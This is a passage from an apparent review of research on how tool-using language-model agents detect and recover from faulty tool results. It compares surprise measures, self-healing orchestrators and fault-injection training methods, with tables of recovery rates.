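The false status, which the surprise measure missed, was also the replacement most likely to cause an unwanted change. At the injected call and the calls after it, the error message changed the model's preferred action 28 times, and 16 of those changes were to read the data again. The false status changed the preferred action 15 times. Nine of those changes were to an action that alters the shop's records, and none were to read the data again. For example, if the false status shows a "pending" order as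 "delivered", the agent may start a return instead of a cancellation.

Xu and colleagues replayed fixed sequences of actions, so they measured the model's immediate preferences, not whether it completed any task. They tested one small model and did not turn the measure into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

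### Matching the repair to the fault

*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* describes a program around the agent that handles part of the recovery in place of the model. The program classifies each failure and chooses a repair. It can wait and retry after a timeout, correct the arguments after a rejected call, fetch data again if it is outdated, or consult another source when two results conflict. It can make only a fixed number of repairs, and a verifier checks the outcome.

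On 100 simulated tasks, this program succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for one that only retried. Retrying is cheap and fixes most brief faults, so the difference was small. With a budget of one repair, it grew to 94.0% against 85.3%, and starting again with a new plan reached 88.2%. These are the success rates in runs where a fault occurred, for four of the seven types:

| Fault | Retrying only (%) | Chosen repair (%) |
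|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 62.9 | 79.3 |
| Unavailable tool | 64.4 | 75.3 |
| Outdated data | 73.1 | 100.0 |
| Contradictory data | 85.7 | 100.0 |

The main benchmark uses fixed programs as the agent instead of a language model, and the researchers wrote both the faults and the repairs. The results show that once the program knows what went wrong, a suitable repair works better than blind retrying, which is useful but unsurprising.

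The main result on silent faults is weaker still. When tools returned believable wrong values, the full system let none through, compared with 17.6% without its verifier. But the verifier could hardly fail, because it checked results against the tasks' own success criteria, which no deployed system has. With a live model, retrying, replanning and the chosen repairs each completed every run in a set of 15 tasks. Switching on the verifier raised success from 29 of 30 runs to 30 of 30, so the test was too easy to show whether the verifier helps.

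### Training on faults

Training could in principle teach an agent to notice and handle faults without extra checks. PALADIN (Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on examples of recovery from injected execution errors. Kraishan cites a rise in recovery from 23.75% for untrained agents to 89.86% with PALADIN. That is much larger than the effect of any prompt or monitor described here, though the tasks and the definition of recovery differ. Training may not account for the whole increase, because PALADIN also looks up examples of successful recoveries while it runs, as *Outcome Monitors* notes.

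Fission-GRPO (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a reinforcement-learning method, likewise aims to teach models to recover from execution errors. Both methods deal with obvious faults, so a high recovery rate doesn't show that the agent would doubt a wrong but believable total. It also doesn't show whether the trained agent has become too quick to distrust or abandon working tools.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, asked whether training on one kind of disturbance protects against another. They borrowed domain randomisation from robotics, where engineers vary the friction, lighting or weight in a simulator so that the real world looks like one more variation. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 examples, which contained typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions but no faulty tool results.

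The test then replaced the result of the model's first tool call with a timeout, a rate limit, a refused login, a server error, broken JSON or a notice that a parameter was no longer valid. To pass, the model had to make the correct call on its next turn. The last column below follows from the clean scores and the drops that the paper reports:

| Training of the 3B model | Correct on clean tasks (%) | Correct after an injected error (%) |
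|---|---|---|
| None for tool use beyond the released model | 60.8 | 37.1 |
| Imitation of clean examples | 59.8 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on clean examples | 63.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on altered examples | 64.3 | 41.2 |

Training on the altered examples improved recovery by about 9 points over training on clean ones, without lowering the clean score. These errors did not appear in training, so some of what the model learned carried over. The gain over the released model is only about 4 points, because ordinary reinforcement learning had made recovery slightly worse. A model trained to imitate clean examples lost nearly all its ability to recover. A developer who looked only at clean scores would have seen almost no difference between that model and the others.

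Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to persistence, and their breakdown of the failures supports this. The model failed 808 times after training on clean examples and 702 times after training on altered ones. The share of failures in which it made no further call fell from 47.0% to 34.2%, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460. The model had learned to keep trying. The test always rewards this and gives no credit for stopping, even after a refused login. The same habit would hurt the model in ToolMaze's linear tasks, and retrying a timed-out refund could pay the customer twice.

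All six faults in this test were visible, so it also omits silent faults. The clean tasks don't measure false alarms either, because they grade only the tool call, not whether the model believes a correct result. To train for silent faults, a developer would need wrong values that the agent could catch, mixed with equally surprising true results. The final test should use kinds of wrong value that were absent from training. Otherwise the model could score well by learning the injector's patterns, such as always changing a number by 20 to 60%.
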